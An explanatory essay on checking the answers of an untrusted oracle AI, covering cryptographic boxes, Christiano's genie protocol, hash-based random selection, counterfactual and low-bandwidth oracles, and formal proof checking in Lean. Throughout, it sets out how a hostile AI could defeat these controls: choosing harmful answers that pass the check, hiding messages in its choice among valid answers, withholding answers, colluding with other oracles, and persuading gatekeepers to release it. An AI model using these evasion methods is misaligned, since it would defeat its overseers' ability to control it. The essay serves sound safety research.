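# Checking the answers of an untrusted oracle AI, and whether the same limit binds people who build AGI themselves

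## The task: accepting an answer from an AI you do not trust

An oracle AI can act on the world only by answering questions. Writers on AI safety have discussed the idea since the 2000s as a cautious way to use a machine much more capable than its users, for instance to obtain a cure for a disease or the design of another AI that could safely be given more freedom. But the machine may have goals of its own, and its users may not know what they are. They then cannot rely on its assurance that an answer is safe, and somebody has to judge the answer on other grounds.

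Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) made this problem concrete. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, and at the time, one that reliably acted well towards people was called a "friendly AI". Christiano, who described himself as a cryptographer and not an AI researcher, imagined that someone presents the design of a self-improving AI called Hal. Nobody can show that Hal is friendly, and it would probably do enormous harm if its owners simply told it to make a friendly AI, but it may well be clever enough to design one. Christiano also assumed, optimistically by his own account, that researchers have by then identified a class of programs whose friendliness a computer can verify.

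The owners give Hal information about the world and a couple of hours to run inside a sealed computation. The computation also contains an arbiter, a program that carries out the friendliness test. Hal may give the arbiter the code of one AI. If the code passes, the arbiter deletes Hal and runs the new AI in its place, and the new AI may send out a single message. If the code fails, nothing leaves the computation.

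The confinement was cryptographic. Christiano later said he thought the cryptography was fine, but he no longer endorsed the post or found it interesting. Others still work on this half of the scheme, and *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026) proposes a different technique that needs no unproven computational assumptions. When readers attacked the confinement, Christiano answered that the weak point was the friendliness test. If the test wrongly passed a dangerous AI, that AI would be released however good the confinement was. He accepted that certifying friendliness is probably incredibly difficult, but expected it to be much easier than finding a friendly AI.

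### Oracles, seed AIs and the parts of a check

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, defines an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and interacts with people only through text messages. Confinement limits how the oracle can act but doesn't determine its goals. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, including which information to gather, which of countless possible replies to choose, and how to improve its own code.

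A seed AI is a first AI that people write themselves, intending it to improve itself up to and beyond human ability. For example, a program of modest ability might redesign its own learning algorithm, use the better algorithm to redesign it again, and so on, so that people wrote only the first version. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated this as the default way superintelligence would arrive. Hal is a seed AI that its owners want to use as an oracle, so both terms can apply to it.

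Suppose someone asks an oracle whether 8,051 is prime, and the oracle answers that it is not and offers 83 as a divisor. One multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, confirms the answer. The *specification* is a precise statement of what an answer must satisfy, here that the offered number divides 8,051 and lies strictly between 1 and 8,051. The number 83 is a *certificate*, extra material that makes the answer quick to check. *Automation and Validation* (Cook, 2025) describes certificates as ways of verifying a result with far less effort than finding it took. The *checker* is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects the answer, in this case anyone with a pencil. The *trusted base* is everything that has to work correctly for the verdict to be reliable, here the person's arithmetic, or the code and chip if a computer does the calculation. The oracle is outside the trusted base because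 the check works even if the oracle is hostile.

Christiano's scheme has the same parts, but they are much harder to fill in. The arbiter is the checker. For the specification, a commenter on the 2010 post imagined a system of equations whose every solution provably encodes the source code of a friendly AI. People might have no hope of finding a solution themselves, but they could easily plug in a candidate from Hal. The certificate could be a proof that Hal supplies with the code, for instance one showing that the new program follows from a program people already accept as friendly, by steps that each preserve friendliness. The trusted base contains the arbiter and its hardware. It also contains the specification, because even a flawless proof that a program satisfies the equations is useless if the equations fail to capture friendliness. One sceptical commenter thought this was the real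 difficulty: "The problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms." Christiano's rule was never to make an arbiter more powerful than its builders can verify, which protects against a faulty or deceptive arbiter but not against wrong equations.

### Correct, safe to use, safe to read

Someone who checks an answer may want to know whether it is correct, whether using it is safe, and whether reading it is safe. People treat these as one question because, with ordinary sources, a correct answer is usually also safe to use and to read.

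Suppose engineers ask an oracle for a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as anything on sale. They build cells to the design, and the cells hold the charge, so the answer is correct. But the engineers' specification left out what the cells give off after five years in a hot climate. A malicious oracle could choose a chemistry that passes every measurement and poisons people later, when a billion cells are in use. Armstrong has this in mind when he warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". The answer may also be unsafe to read. The design comes with forty pages of explanation, written by the oracle, which the engineers need in order to build anything. Some of those pages may serve to persuade the team that the next stage of the work requires a network connection, and measuring the cells would not reveal this.

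An oracle can be dangerous even when it answers in good faith. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined a person asking a friendly oracle how to take over the world and getting an answer that works.

The danger of merely reading an answer is more open to dispute. Armstrong points to experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who won ten dollars if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. The danger is therefore not imaginary, but five games between humans give little idea of how often a machine would succeed, or against whom. In a comment on Christiano's post, one reader suggested having the AI write a textbook on friendliness, from which people could learn to build a friendly AI that they fully understood. Christiano said he would be very afraid of giving an untrusted AI such a powerful channel, even if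 several generations of researchers each rewrote the book for the next, because a book that took over one reader's mind could get that reader to write an equally harmful successor. Another commenter doubted that text and diagrams, read slowly in the usual way, could rapidly and reliably take over anybody's mind, but conceded that nobody could trust the book's methods for building an AI. The problem is then again whether the answer is safe to use.

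The arbiter in the 2010 scheme removes the danger of reading the code by ensuring that no person reads it. The owners learn only one bit, pass or fail, before the new AI produces any output. They must therefore put everything they care about in the specification beforehand, since no person will look over the code and notice that something is odd.

### Two errors with different costs

A checker can accept an unsafe answer (false acceptance) or reject a safe one (false rejection). A false rejection "isn't the end of the world", as a commenter on the 2010 post wrote, because the owners lose only time and can improve the checker and ask again. A false acceptance may leave them with a hostile superintelligence running and no further chance to correct anything.

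Let *p* be the probability that an answer that passed the check is unsafe, *L* the loss from using an unsafe answer, and *G* the gain from using a safe one now instead of going without. Using the answer is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *p*)*G* exceeds *pL*, that is, if *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is a thousand times the gain, *p* must be below about 0.1%. If the loss is human extinction and the gain is avoiding a few years' delay, the ratio is far larger, and *p* must be far smaller.

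The irreversibility of a false acceptance is partly an assumption. Yudkowsky asked for zero nonrecoverable errors in the first version of an AI to pass human ability. He listed this among assumptions that are "conservative" in the sense a bridge engineer uses when planning for ten times the expected traffic. He noted that futurists considered the opposite assumption conservative, namely that somebody can always pull the plug. He also thought a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, so he did not see this as only a safety margin.

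False rejection can do harm too. A checker that rejects every answer avoids false acceptances but is useless. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI that wants to design a particle accelerator a certain way and justifies this with a physics argument that people cannot understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it, but a policy of refusing whatever they do not understand permanently rules out a large range of things the AI could do. Competition adds to the risk. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* warned that people who insist on an AI that only gives advice may be overrun by the machines of someone less patient, and they could not then recover the lost time.

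### Adversarial selection

The probability *p* is much higher for an untrusted AI than for a merely unreliable tool. Suppose a million different battery designs would pass the engineers' tests, and ten of them poison people. A source that picked one of the million at random would produce a poisonous design once in a hundred thousand tries, on average. An AI that wants to poison people, and can tell the designs apart, picks one of the ten every time. Choosing the answer that best serves the AI's own ends, among all those that would pass the check, is called adversarial selection. Because of it, a checker's good record on ordinary answers is poor evidence of how it will do against a hostile source. The record reflects how common the gaps in the check are, but a hostile source needs only one gap that it can find. A comment under Christiano's post makes a similar point, that any false positives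 at all are bad when "you have a transhuman looking for pathologically bad cases".

The share of passing answers that are dangerous matters, and Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, expects it to be small. Fischer argued in the discussion that, as long as the users' request is not too ambitious, an output is dangerous only if something chose it for a goal that differs from theirs. On that view, most of the danger goes away once the AI can no longer choose among the passing answers. The essayist Gwern disagreed, arguing that ordinary plans are full of respectable options that happen to be insecure. In Gwern's example, an oracle's plan for curing cancer needs a database. Two standard products would do equally well, but one ships with default passwords. An oracle that would benefit from a leak of its own code recommends that one every time and gives truthful reasons. That single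 choice is enough to make the plan dangerous, and a reader who checks the plan line by line finds nothing false in it.

### Two claims

The first claim to test is that people cannot verify the useful outputs of a powerful untrusted AI. People can easily check the factors of 8,051, but the claim is about answers that would change their situation, such as a design for a safe AGI or a technology to be used on a large scale. There is no agreed specification for checking such answers, and an adversarial AI can select one that exploits whatever the checker overlooks. Someone who believes the claim will expect little from an oracle beyond answers to small, well-defined questions, and will work instead on AI whose goals people have shaped themselves, or on delaying AGI.

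Someone who rejects it can plan to build the oracle first and have it do the safety research. Eric Drexler takes roughly this position. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that many diverse systems can yield trustworthy answers even if none of them deserves trust. In his proposal, some systems propose answers, others criticise them, and they communicate little with each other. He concludes that the case for restricting AI development should not rest on a supposed need for breakthroughs in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

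The second claim is that the limit applies equally to a seed AI that people write. It builds on Christiano's remark in the 2010 discussion that the arbiter needs to judge only programs of one special form, so anyone who hopes to prove any AI friendly will need a test at least that strong. This implies that if no such test is possible for Hal's design, people who write a seed AI have no such test for their own. Yudkowsky disputed in the comments that the two tasks are equally hard. Armstrong argued that people who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI as well, and would then not need the oracle.

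The best route to AGI depends partly on which designs people can verify. If they can verify their own design but not an oracle's, they should write the seed AI themselves rather than use the oracle. If they can verify neither, the inability to check the oracle's design is no reason to prefer their own. The choice then depends on other things, such as how likely the oracle is to be hostile and how likely they are to make a fatal mistake, and waiting is also an option. If they can verify the oracle's design, the same methods should work on a design by honest people, provided those people can also produce the certificate. They may not be able to, because finding a proof is usually harder than checking one, and in that case the oracle route has the advantage.

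Whether the limit binds people who build a seed AI "equally" depends largely on how many of the designs that would pass their review are unsafe. The builders make mistakes, but they do not search for the mistakes most likely to get past their own review, as an untrusted oracle might. That difference protects them a good deal if unsafe designs are a small fraction of those that would pass, as Fischer expects of dangerous answers generally, but hardly at all if most of the designs that would pass are unsafe.

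## Asking only questions whose answers can be checked

The owners of an untrusted oracle could ask only questions whose answers anyone can check, such as what the factors of 8,051 are. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, describes a large family of these questions. Several schemes for getting useful answers from a hostile AI start from that family.

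### Hard to solve, quick to check

Suppose a shipper has six crates that weigh 14, 23, 31, 37, 45 and 52 kg, and wants to know whether some of them together weigh exactly 82 kg. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible selections. With a hundred crates there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and if the weights have enough digits, nobody knows a method that always avoids an impractically long search. But checking a proposed answer takes almost no work, because if someone suggests the 37 kg and 45 kg crates, the shipper only has to add the two weights.

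Yes-or-no questions like this one belong to a class called NP. A question is in NP if every true "yes" has a certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Here the certificate is the list of crates. Another NP question is whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million symbols, where the certificate is the proof. The essay *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* uses the name "NP-oracle" for an AI that passes its certificate to a checking program, which outputs one bit and discards the certificate.

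The definition covers only the answer yes. No selection of the six crates weighs 84 kg, but no list of crates would confirm this, and nobody knows of short certificates for "no" in general. When the checker reports that it received nothing valid, the owners can't tell whether no solution exists, the AI failed to find one, or the AI found one and withheld it. An AI that can withhold solutions therefore chooses some of the bits its owners receive. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte delivered this way, which would take about 8,000 questions. The AI has less freedom than that figure suggests, because it can only change a true yes to a no, not the reverse.

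### The genie protocol

Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), a sequel to his post on cryptographic boxes, describes a way to extract whole solutions from one-bit answers. He imagines a genie that is cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy civilisation. Its owners keep it in a bottle and let it send messages only through a filter they program. They can destroy it or release it into another world, from which it cannot affect people, and it cares more about being released than about destroying civilisation. They can also create new genies at will. In the AI version, the genie is a program whose goal is to have a reward button pressed before a punishment button.

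Christiano's filter reports only whether the genie submitted a valid solution, and it never releases the solution itself. He rejected the obvious filter, which would let through any message that solves the problem, because a valid solution could still be dangerous. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might also contain a threat that tricks its readers, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. The genie has ten minutes to submit a solution, and the filter always reports after exactly ten minutes so that the genie can't send information through its timing. The owners release the genie if the solution was valid and destroy it otherwise.

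A genie cannot cause a false yes, because the filter reports yes only when it has a valid solution. It can cause a false no by withholding a solution, but then the owners destroy it. They also destroy genies that honestly fail. This is harsh, but it doesn't give those genies any influence, because nothing they could submit would change the report.

To extract a proof, the owners first find its length. They ask one genie for a proof one bit long, a new genie for a proof two bits long, and so on, until a genie succeeds at some length *n*. Then they ask for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the report is no, they ask for one that begins with 1. Once they know the first bit, they ask about the next, and after *n* bits they have written out a whole proof without any genie showing it to them.

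In the crate example, six bits can represent each selection, one for each crate from lightest to heaviest, with 1 for a crate that the shipper takes. Three selections weigh 82 kg: 37 and 45 (000110); 14, 31 and 37 (101100); and 14, 23 and 45 (110010). Honest genies produce a yes for solutions beginning 0, 00 and 000, a no for 0000, a yes for 0001, a no for 00010, and a yes for 00011 and 000110. The owners therefore get 000110, the first solution in numerical order, whichever one the genies would have preferred to give them.

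A commenter, jimrandomh, estimated that the method takes about 2*n* questions for an *n*-bit answer, *n* to find the length and *n* to find the bits. Trying every candidate takes up to 2ⁿ checks. For a 100-bit answer, that is about 200 questions, compared with up to about 10³⁰ checks. But a trillion-bit proof would take about two trillion questions, so Christiano also sketched a faster version.

The faster version finds the length by binary search, which halves the range of possible lengths with each question. About 40 questions are enough for lengths up to a trillion, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. The owners then add random conditions to the problem, each satisfied by half of all possible strings. If *N* proofs have the right length, about *N*/2ᵏ of them satisfy *k* conditions, so roughly one is left when *k* is near log₂ *N*. Since *N* is at most 2ⁿ, the right *k* lies between 0 and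 *n*, and another binary search finds it in about 40 more questions, for a total of about 80. The last genie may send its whole proof through the filter, because it can find only one message that would pass. The owners receive a random proof this time, rather than the first in numerical order, but the genie still cannot choose which one.

The filter alone guarantees that the answer is correct. The long series of questions is meant to remove the AI's choice among correct answers, because that choice makes adversarial selection possible. An AI that freely picks one of *N* correct answers sends log₂ *N* bits of its own choosing. A proof with a thousand places where either of two wordings would do can therefore hold a hidden message of a thousand bits. Christiano claimed that the genies had exactly zero influence over the solution, in a strong sense that he found difficult to formalise. He accepted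 that a typical solution might still be deadly, for instance if almost every cure for cancer also killed everyone.

### How the genies can cheat

The protocol fails if the genies act together. Suppose they all want the shipper to take the crates of 14, 23 and 45 kg (110010). When the owners ask for a solution that begins with 0, the genie knows one but submits nothing. The next genie submits one that begins with 1. When the owners ask for one that begins with 10, another genie withholds 101100. After that the genies can answer honestly, because 110010 is the only solution left. The owners have destroyed two genies that could have answered, but every yes came with a valid certificate, so they see no sign that anything is wrong. In the comments on Christiano's post, jsteinhardt described a similar plan for proofs, in which the genies all aim for the first proof in numerical order that contains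 some harmful message.

The genies would not need to communicate to coordinate. Yudkowsky pointed to timeless decision theory, his proposal that an agent should choose as though it were settling the choice of every agent that reasons the same way. Genies that follow it can predict that they are all in similar situations and settle on the same plan. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, suggested thinking of the genies as making a single decision that fixes what each of them does. If that is right, the owners gain nothing by splitting the problem into many small questions, and might as well ask one large question and threaten all the genies at once. The commenter cousin_it recalled discussing with Wei Dai similar scenarios in which an AI that considers many possible worlds outside its box conspires with other AIs.

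Christiano replied that his scheme didn't depend on keeping the genies apart, and that he would let them talk freely. A genie that stays silent when it could have answered suffers its worst possible fate, and nothing later genies do can make up for it. The scheme works only if the genies have the right preferences. Another commenter, nshepperd, imagined genies that want paperclips, staples or spoons. Together they could free a successor that makes a little of each, and they would do so if they valued that more than avoiding the punishment. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme. He said he needed AIs that value human generosity now above world domination later, such as one that only wants to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible.

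About two years later, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he still believed this, since a genie might commit itself to cooperating before it has looked for a proof and learned whether it is a winner or a loser. At that stage, a plan that sacrifices a few genies could look like a good bet to all of them. Christiano answered that he had learned much since writing the post and that the scheme doesn't work. He added a note to the post saying so and crediting Wei Dai and cousin_it. According to an earlier note, the gap in the argument is that nobody knows how to prove a statement of the form "a rational agent will do X". For example, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might hold back because it fears that it is only a simulation and that the real button gets pressed if and only if the simulated AI refrains.

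Even with such a proof, the owners would have to give the AI the right preferences and keep them fixed while it improved itself. The commenter DanArmak thought this might be the hardest part of building a friendly AI, while Christiano thought it was much easier when the goal is as simple as a button. Either way, the protocol offers little protection against an AI whose goals nobody knows. With the filter, a yes from such an AI still means it has found a valid solution, but the owners have no reason to believe a no.

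### Other ways to take away the choice

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* replaces the threat of punishment with a way to prove that the answer is no. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering questions that depend on the verifier's private random choices. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, randomly swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts.

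Methods like this can confirm the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took (a result known as IP = PSPACE). This includes claims such as "no solution begins with 0". The owners can therefore ask for the numerically first of the shortest solutions, so that only one answer is acceptable. A genie that withholds 000110 can no longer pretend that no such solution exists, because it would have to prove it. It can still refuse to answer, but the owners will notice.

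According to the essay, an AI's refusal to answer some questions could defeat this approach. By answering some questions and not others, an AI could lead its owners to ask different questions and carry out a plan of its choosing. The owners could stop using an AI that seems to hold back, but to judge that, they would have to know how hard each question was. They could also commit in advance to a strategy for what to ask next, but they would need to have worked out most of the plan themselves.

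Proving that no solution exists may also take far more work than finding one. A reader of Christiano's post suggested that the AI could supply its answer with a proof that no shorter answer exists. Christiano expected that a hundred smart people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could show their proof was the shortest. The interactive method has the same problem, and its advocate did not know how much extra computation the prover would need.

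Fischer's method in *How to safely use an optimizer* lets the AI choose only from a random fraction of the answers. The owners randomly pick a hash function, a rule that assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to *m* − 1 as if by chance. They accept an answer only if it passes their ordinary tests and its number is 0. If *D* of the passing answers are dangerous, the probability that at least one of them has the number 0 is at most *D*/*m*. If *S* answers pass in total, the probability that none of them has the number 0 is less than *m*/*S*.

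In the battery example, a million designs pass the engineers' tests, and ten of them poison people. With *m* = 20,000, the probability that a poisonous design survives is at most 0.05%, and the probability that no design survives is less than 2%. Previously, the AI could pick a poisonous design every time. The two bounds multiply to *D*/*S* for any *m*, so the engineers can lower one only by raising the other. If half of the passing designs were poisonous, no choice of *m* would help.

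The engineers don't know *D* or *S*, and Fischer did not know how to choose *m* in practice, though he expected a wide range of values to work. If no answer arrives, the engineers may be tempted to try a smaller *m*, and a patient AI could withhold safe answers until *m* was small enough for a dangerous one to get through. As a remedy, Fischer proposed comparing several oracles, but he noted that this fails if all sufficiently capable oracles settle on the same deception.

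### Oracles with nothing to gain from their answers

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), later revised with Xavier O'Rorke, Armstrong approaches the problem through the oracle's reward. He assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some message would persuade its user, Alice, to let it out and thereby give it the maximum reward. Alice doesn't know how long that message is. Armstrong's two designs are meant to ensure that the oracle either gains nothing from sending the message or has no room for it.

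In the counterfactual oracle, an unlikely random event *E* erases the answer before anyone reads it. The oracle earns a reward only when this happens. Let *F* be the quantity that Alice asks about, such as a company's profit next year, and let *o* be the oracle's prediction. Its reward is

*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*ₑ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring predictions under which the best policy is to state one's true expectation. One example is −(*F* − *o*)². The average of (*F* − *o*)² equals the variance of *F*, which the oracle can't change, plus the square of the gap between *o* and the average of *F*. The oracle therefore does best by closing the gap, and it predicts what will happen on average if nobody reads its prediction. When people do read it, the reward is zero whatever they do next, so the oracle gains nothing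 by manipulating them.

In Armstrong's test of the idea, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Published predictions were partly self-fulfilling: a company that would have made 6 without a published prediction made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. When trained only on erased predictions, the network learned to predict the profits companies make when nobody hears the prediction. The reward rule therefore works as intended on a simple learner. The network had no way to scheme, so the test gives no evidence about a hostile one.

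The design needs an automatic system that can find the value of *F* after an erasure without anyone reading the answer. For a forecast, the system only has to wait, but for a battery design it would have to build and test the battery. After an erasure, Alice must also wait until the matter is settled before asking the same question again, because otherwise the oracle would be predicting a world in which people had read a second oracle's answer.

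The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list that Alice supplies. A choice from *k* answers conveys log₂ *k* bits, so a choice from 32 conveys 5 bits and a choice from 1,000 conveys about 10. Alice must keep the list short enough that the choice can't convey the dangerous message. If she asks which company's shares will do best, she can wait a year and give the oracle a reward of (*k* − *r*)/(*k* − 1), where *r* is the rank of the company it chose. The reward is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. She can also ask less exact questions. She could have the oracle pick one of a thousand research projects, fund that project and another drawn at random from the list, and reward the oracle if she judges that its pick turned out better.

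With this method, people read the oracle's answer, so a prediction may bring about what it predicts. Armstrong thinks the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

Several short answers can also together carry a message too long for any one of them. Armstrong supposes that the dangerous message is 6 bits long and that Alice faces a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the rest. She asks one oracle for the first digit of the right door and another for the second. Each digit has ten possible values, so each oracle can send only three bits of the message, but together they can send all six. They have a reason to cooperate because Alice can't reward either of them until she has both digits. If there were instead ten doors, each leading to ten more, with a sign behind the right first door, she could check the first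 digit and reward the oracle for it before asking for the second.

Both designs assume that the task is episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about its reward before the question is closed. An oracle with longer-lasting goals could spread a message over many answers, and a hundred choices from lists of 32 would give it 500 bits. The designs also assume that separate oracles don't cooperate, and the genie protocol failed because of that same assumption. Suppose one oracle's answer is erased while people are reading the answers of others. If one of those others persuades people to release it and then gives every oracle the maximum reward, the oracle whose answer was erased benefits too. So each oracle may have a reason to follow a policy of including the persuasive message, even though its own message can't gain it any reward when people read it.

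*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes causal oracles, which consider only what their predictions bring about, from acausal ones, which also consider other ways in which the world depends on what they predict. It concludes that an oracle that considers neither would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody currently knows how to train an AI to make this more likely. That is a serious problem for Armstrong's designs, because an untrusted AI may not be trying to maximise the reward that Alice defines. A counterfactual oracle with other goals has a lot of room to pursue them, because its answers can be any length. The short list still helps somewhat in that case, because it leaves the AI little room to persuade anyone. But it does not make the chosen answer safe to act on, since a hostile oracle can use its ten bits to pick the one research project in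 a thousand that would end in disaster.

Armstrong later offered $1,000 in *Contest* for good questions to put to the two designs.

### Would a checkable answer be worth having?

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, includes the claim that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He uses "pivotal" for an act large enough to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, which he does not advocate but offers as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He argues that people would not need the AI if they could do something that large unaided, so its plan must rely on facts about the world that they don't know, and that without those facts they can't work out what the plan will do.

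The last step doesn't hold for every kind of answer. People can confirm the factors of a number without knowing how anyone found them, and a short program can check a proof that no human could have discovered. Yudkowsky's argument also relies on another item on his list, that an AGI's outputs act through the real world, which people only partly know. This is a good reason to distrust an engineering plan, but it gives little reason to distrust a proof when the owners learn only that it is valid.

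Yudkowsky largely agrees with this. In a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes, he said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, theorem-proving AI would immediately become the obvious thing to work on. He thought that an AI with superhuman ability at formal proofs, but without goals of its own, might be much easier to build than other powerful AIs, but said he wouldn't know how to build one without killing everybody. The remaining disagreement is about whether any such theorem exists.

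Yudkowsky's earlier *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* gives his reason for doubting it. The page, on the explanatory website Arbital, is an imagined conversation in which Alice keeps proposing restrictions on a question-answering AI and Bob finds a way around each. When she suggests a sealed chamber on the Moon, he points out that radio waves would still leave it. When she adds three layers of simulation to hide the hardware from the AI, he says it could manipulate the people who read its messages. When she limits its output to a few bits and asks which of two policies would better get the world out of danger, he says the answer could steer people towards building a hostile AI. She ends with an AI that proves theorems chosen in advance from Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the AI.

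Bob agrees that this might work, but calls it useless. Alice objects that it could advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob answers that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, spend most of their effort thinking up theorems and little proving them. If they had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. An AI that suggested theorems would be more useful, but its suggestions would give it a lot of room to influence the design of future AIs.

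That estimate reflects one group's research, and people who write software or design chips more often know exactly what they want to prove. Bob also sets a demanding standard by requiring the oracle to be pivotal. If governments or companies found another way to hold off competing projects, an oracle could be worth having without meeting that standard. Still, several writers have tried to meet it, and one can test each of their proposals by asking whether a correct answer would also be safe.

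Breaking codes and finding flaws in software are the uses most like the factoring example. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* considers them clearly possible but probably not pivotal. People can check a decryption key by trying it on the file, and when only one key works, the AI can't exploit a choice between correct answers. The danger is in how the owners use the key and how others react when they learn of the ability. The essay predicts that this news would draw more investment into making AI more capable.

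*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to build a pivotal act out of such answers. In its plan, the owners of a theorem-proving AI use it to earn more than $100 billion, spend the money on an international organisation that monitors dangerous AGI research, and persuade governments to support a ban. The essay puts the cost of America's National Security Agency and Central Intelligence Agency at $10 billion and $15 billion a year, so $100 billion would fund both for four years. The proofs might well be safe, but the pivotal part is political work by people, and no checker can confirm that it will succeed. A commenter observed that these were two plans, one for making money and one for using it, and that a rich backer or a government could supply the money. The post's author agreed, adding that this version could start without waiting for the AI.

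*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* says that a design for nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would clearly be pivotal, but leaves open whether anyone could specify it mathematically. The owners would need the design itself, since a single bit would tell them only that one exists. Interactive proofs could in principle extract the design without giving the AI a choice, but as with the batteries, the specification might leave out a danger, such as what the machines do when they leave the laboratory. Random selection may not help either. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* doubted that dangerous answers are rare among those that would achieve a pivotal act, because most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world.

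The owners could also ask for a better AI. Instead of training a neural network, they would have the oracle search among programs simple or modular enough for people to understand and return the one that scores best on some task. The essay rates this as possibly pivotal. Since the oracle has no choice of program, it can't plant a malicious one. But the essay acknowledges that a high score on a task doesn't show that the program is safe to use elsewhere. The owners would have to read and understand the program, and nobody has defined a class of programs that are both understandable and powerful enough.

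*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives twenty more uses, from quantum-resistant encryption to solving alignment. Commenters objected that most of them have no formal specification, and the author estimated that only two or three would be practical with systems built before the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs far beyond human control. The author also assumes that the oracle itself translates loosely stated problems into formal terms. With an untrusted AI this would be a serious mistake, because the translation has to be trusted, and a hostile oracle could prove a slightly different statement from the one its owners intended.

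The list proposes that an AI counts as aligned if a simulation of all living humans, given unlimited time to study the world the AI creates, would agree that the AI is aligned. No checker could run that simulation, so a certificate would have to be a proof about its outcome. A commenter objected that an AI could create a world designed to look good to the people judging it. The author thought such worlds were uncommon and arise only under intense optimisation, but a hostile oracle that could choose among the AIs meeting the definition would supply that optimisation. Even if the oracle couldn't choose, a valid proof would establish only that the simulated people approve, and the owners would still have to decide whether approval is enough.

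## Having a machine check a proof

The theorem-proving box in Yudkowsky's dialogue relies on a verifier that people can trust even though they distrust the AI. Mathematicians and software engineers have used such programs, called proof assistants, for decades. Most of the cases below involve Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

People first write the specification in a formal language, in which every symbol has one fixed meaning. The oracle then supplies an answer, such as a program, and a formal proof that the answer meets the specification. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if each step is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier steps by one of a short list of rules.

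The kernel checks a proof by matching the symbols in each line against the rules, which takes no insight. In one standard system, S means "the number after", so 2 is short for S(S(0)), and two rules define addition: *m* + 0 = *m*, and *m* + S(*n*) = S(*m* + *n*). The second rule turns 2 + 2 into S(2 + S(0)) and then into S(S(2 + 0)). The first rule turns that into S(S(2)), which is 4. The kernel rejects the whole proof if any line doesn't follow from the rules. A proof with ten million lines takes longer to check but requires the same kind of work.

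The prover's motives don't affect whether the kernel accepts a proof. An argument in ordinary language can mislead people by sounding plausible or skipping an awkward case, but the kernel checks only the symbols. If the rules never lead from true statements to false ones, no oracle can prove a false statement, however clever or hostile it is. One project on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, relies on this to accept contributions from AI agents. According to the project's documentation, even an adversarial agent can't poison the library, because the kernel re-checks every proof.

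The proof doesn't prevent adversarial selection, however, because the oracle still chooses which of the programs that meet the specification to supply.

The trusted base consists of the formal statement, the axioms, any model of the world the statement relies on, the kernel, and the hardware and software that run the kernel. The oracle, its proof, and any software that helped write the proof are outside it. Each trusted part can fail in its own way.

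### When the formal statement misses the meaning

Someone who wants a program that sorts lists might ask for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The kernel can't detect this omission, so somebody has to read the specification closely, or run the program and notice that it is useless.

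In a recent case, experts had been reading the problem statement for 26 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI published a solution by an unreleased model in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on 8 September 2026, with a written paper and a Lean proof.

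*Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) restates the theorem. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force acts on it within a bounded region. As time approaches 1, the fluid's velocity grows without limit, although its total energy stays bounded.

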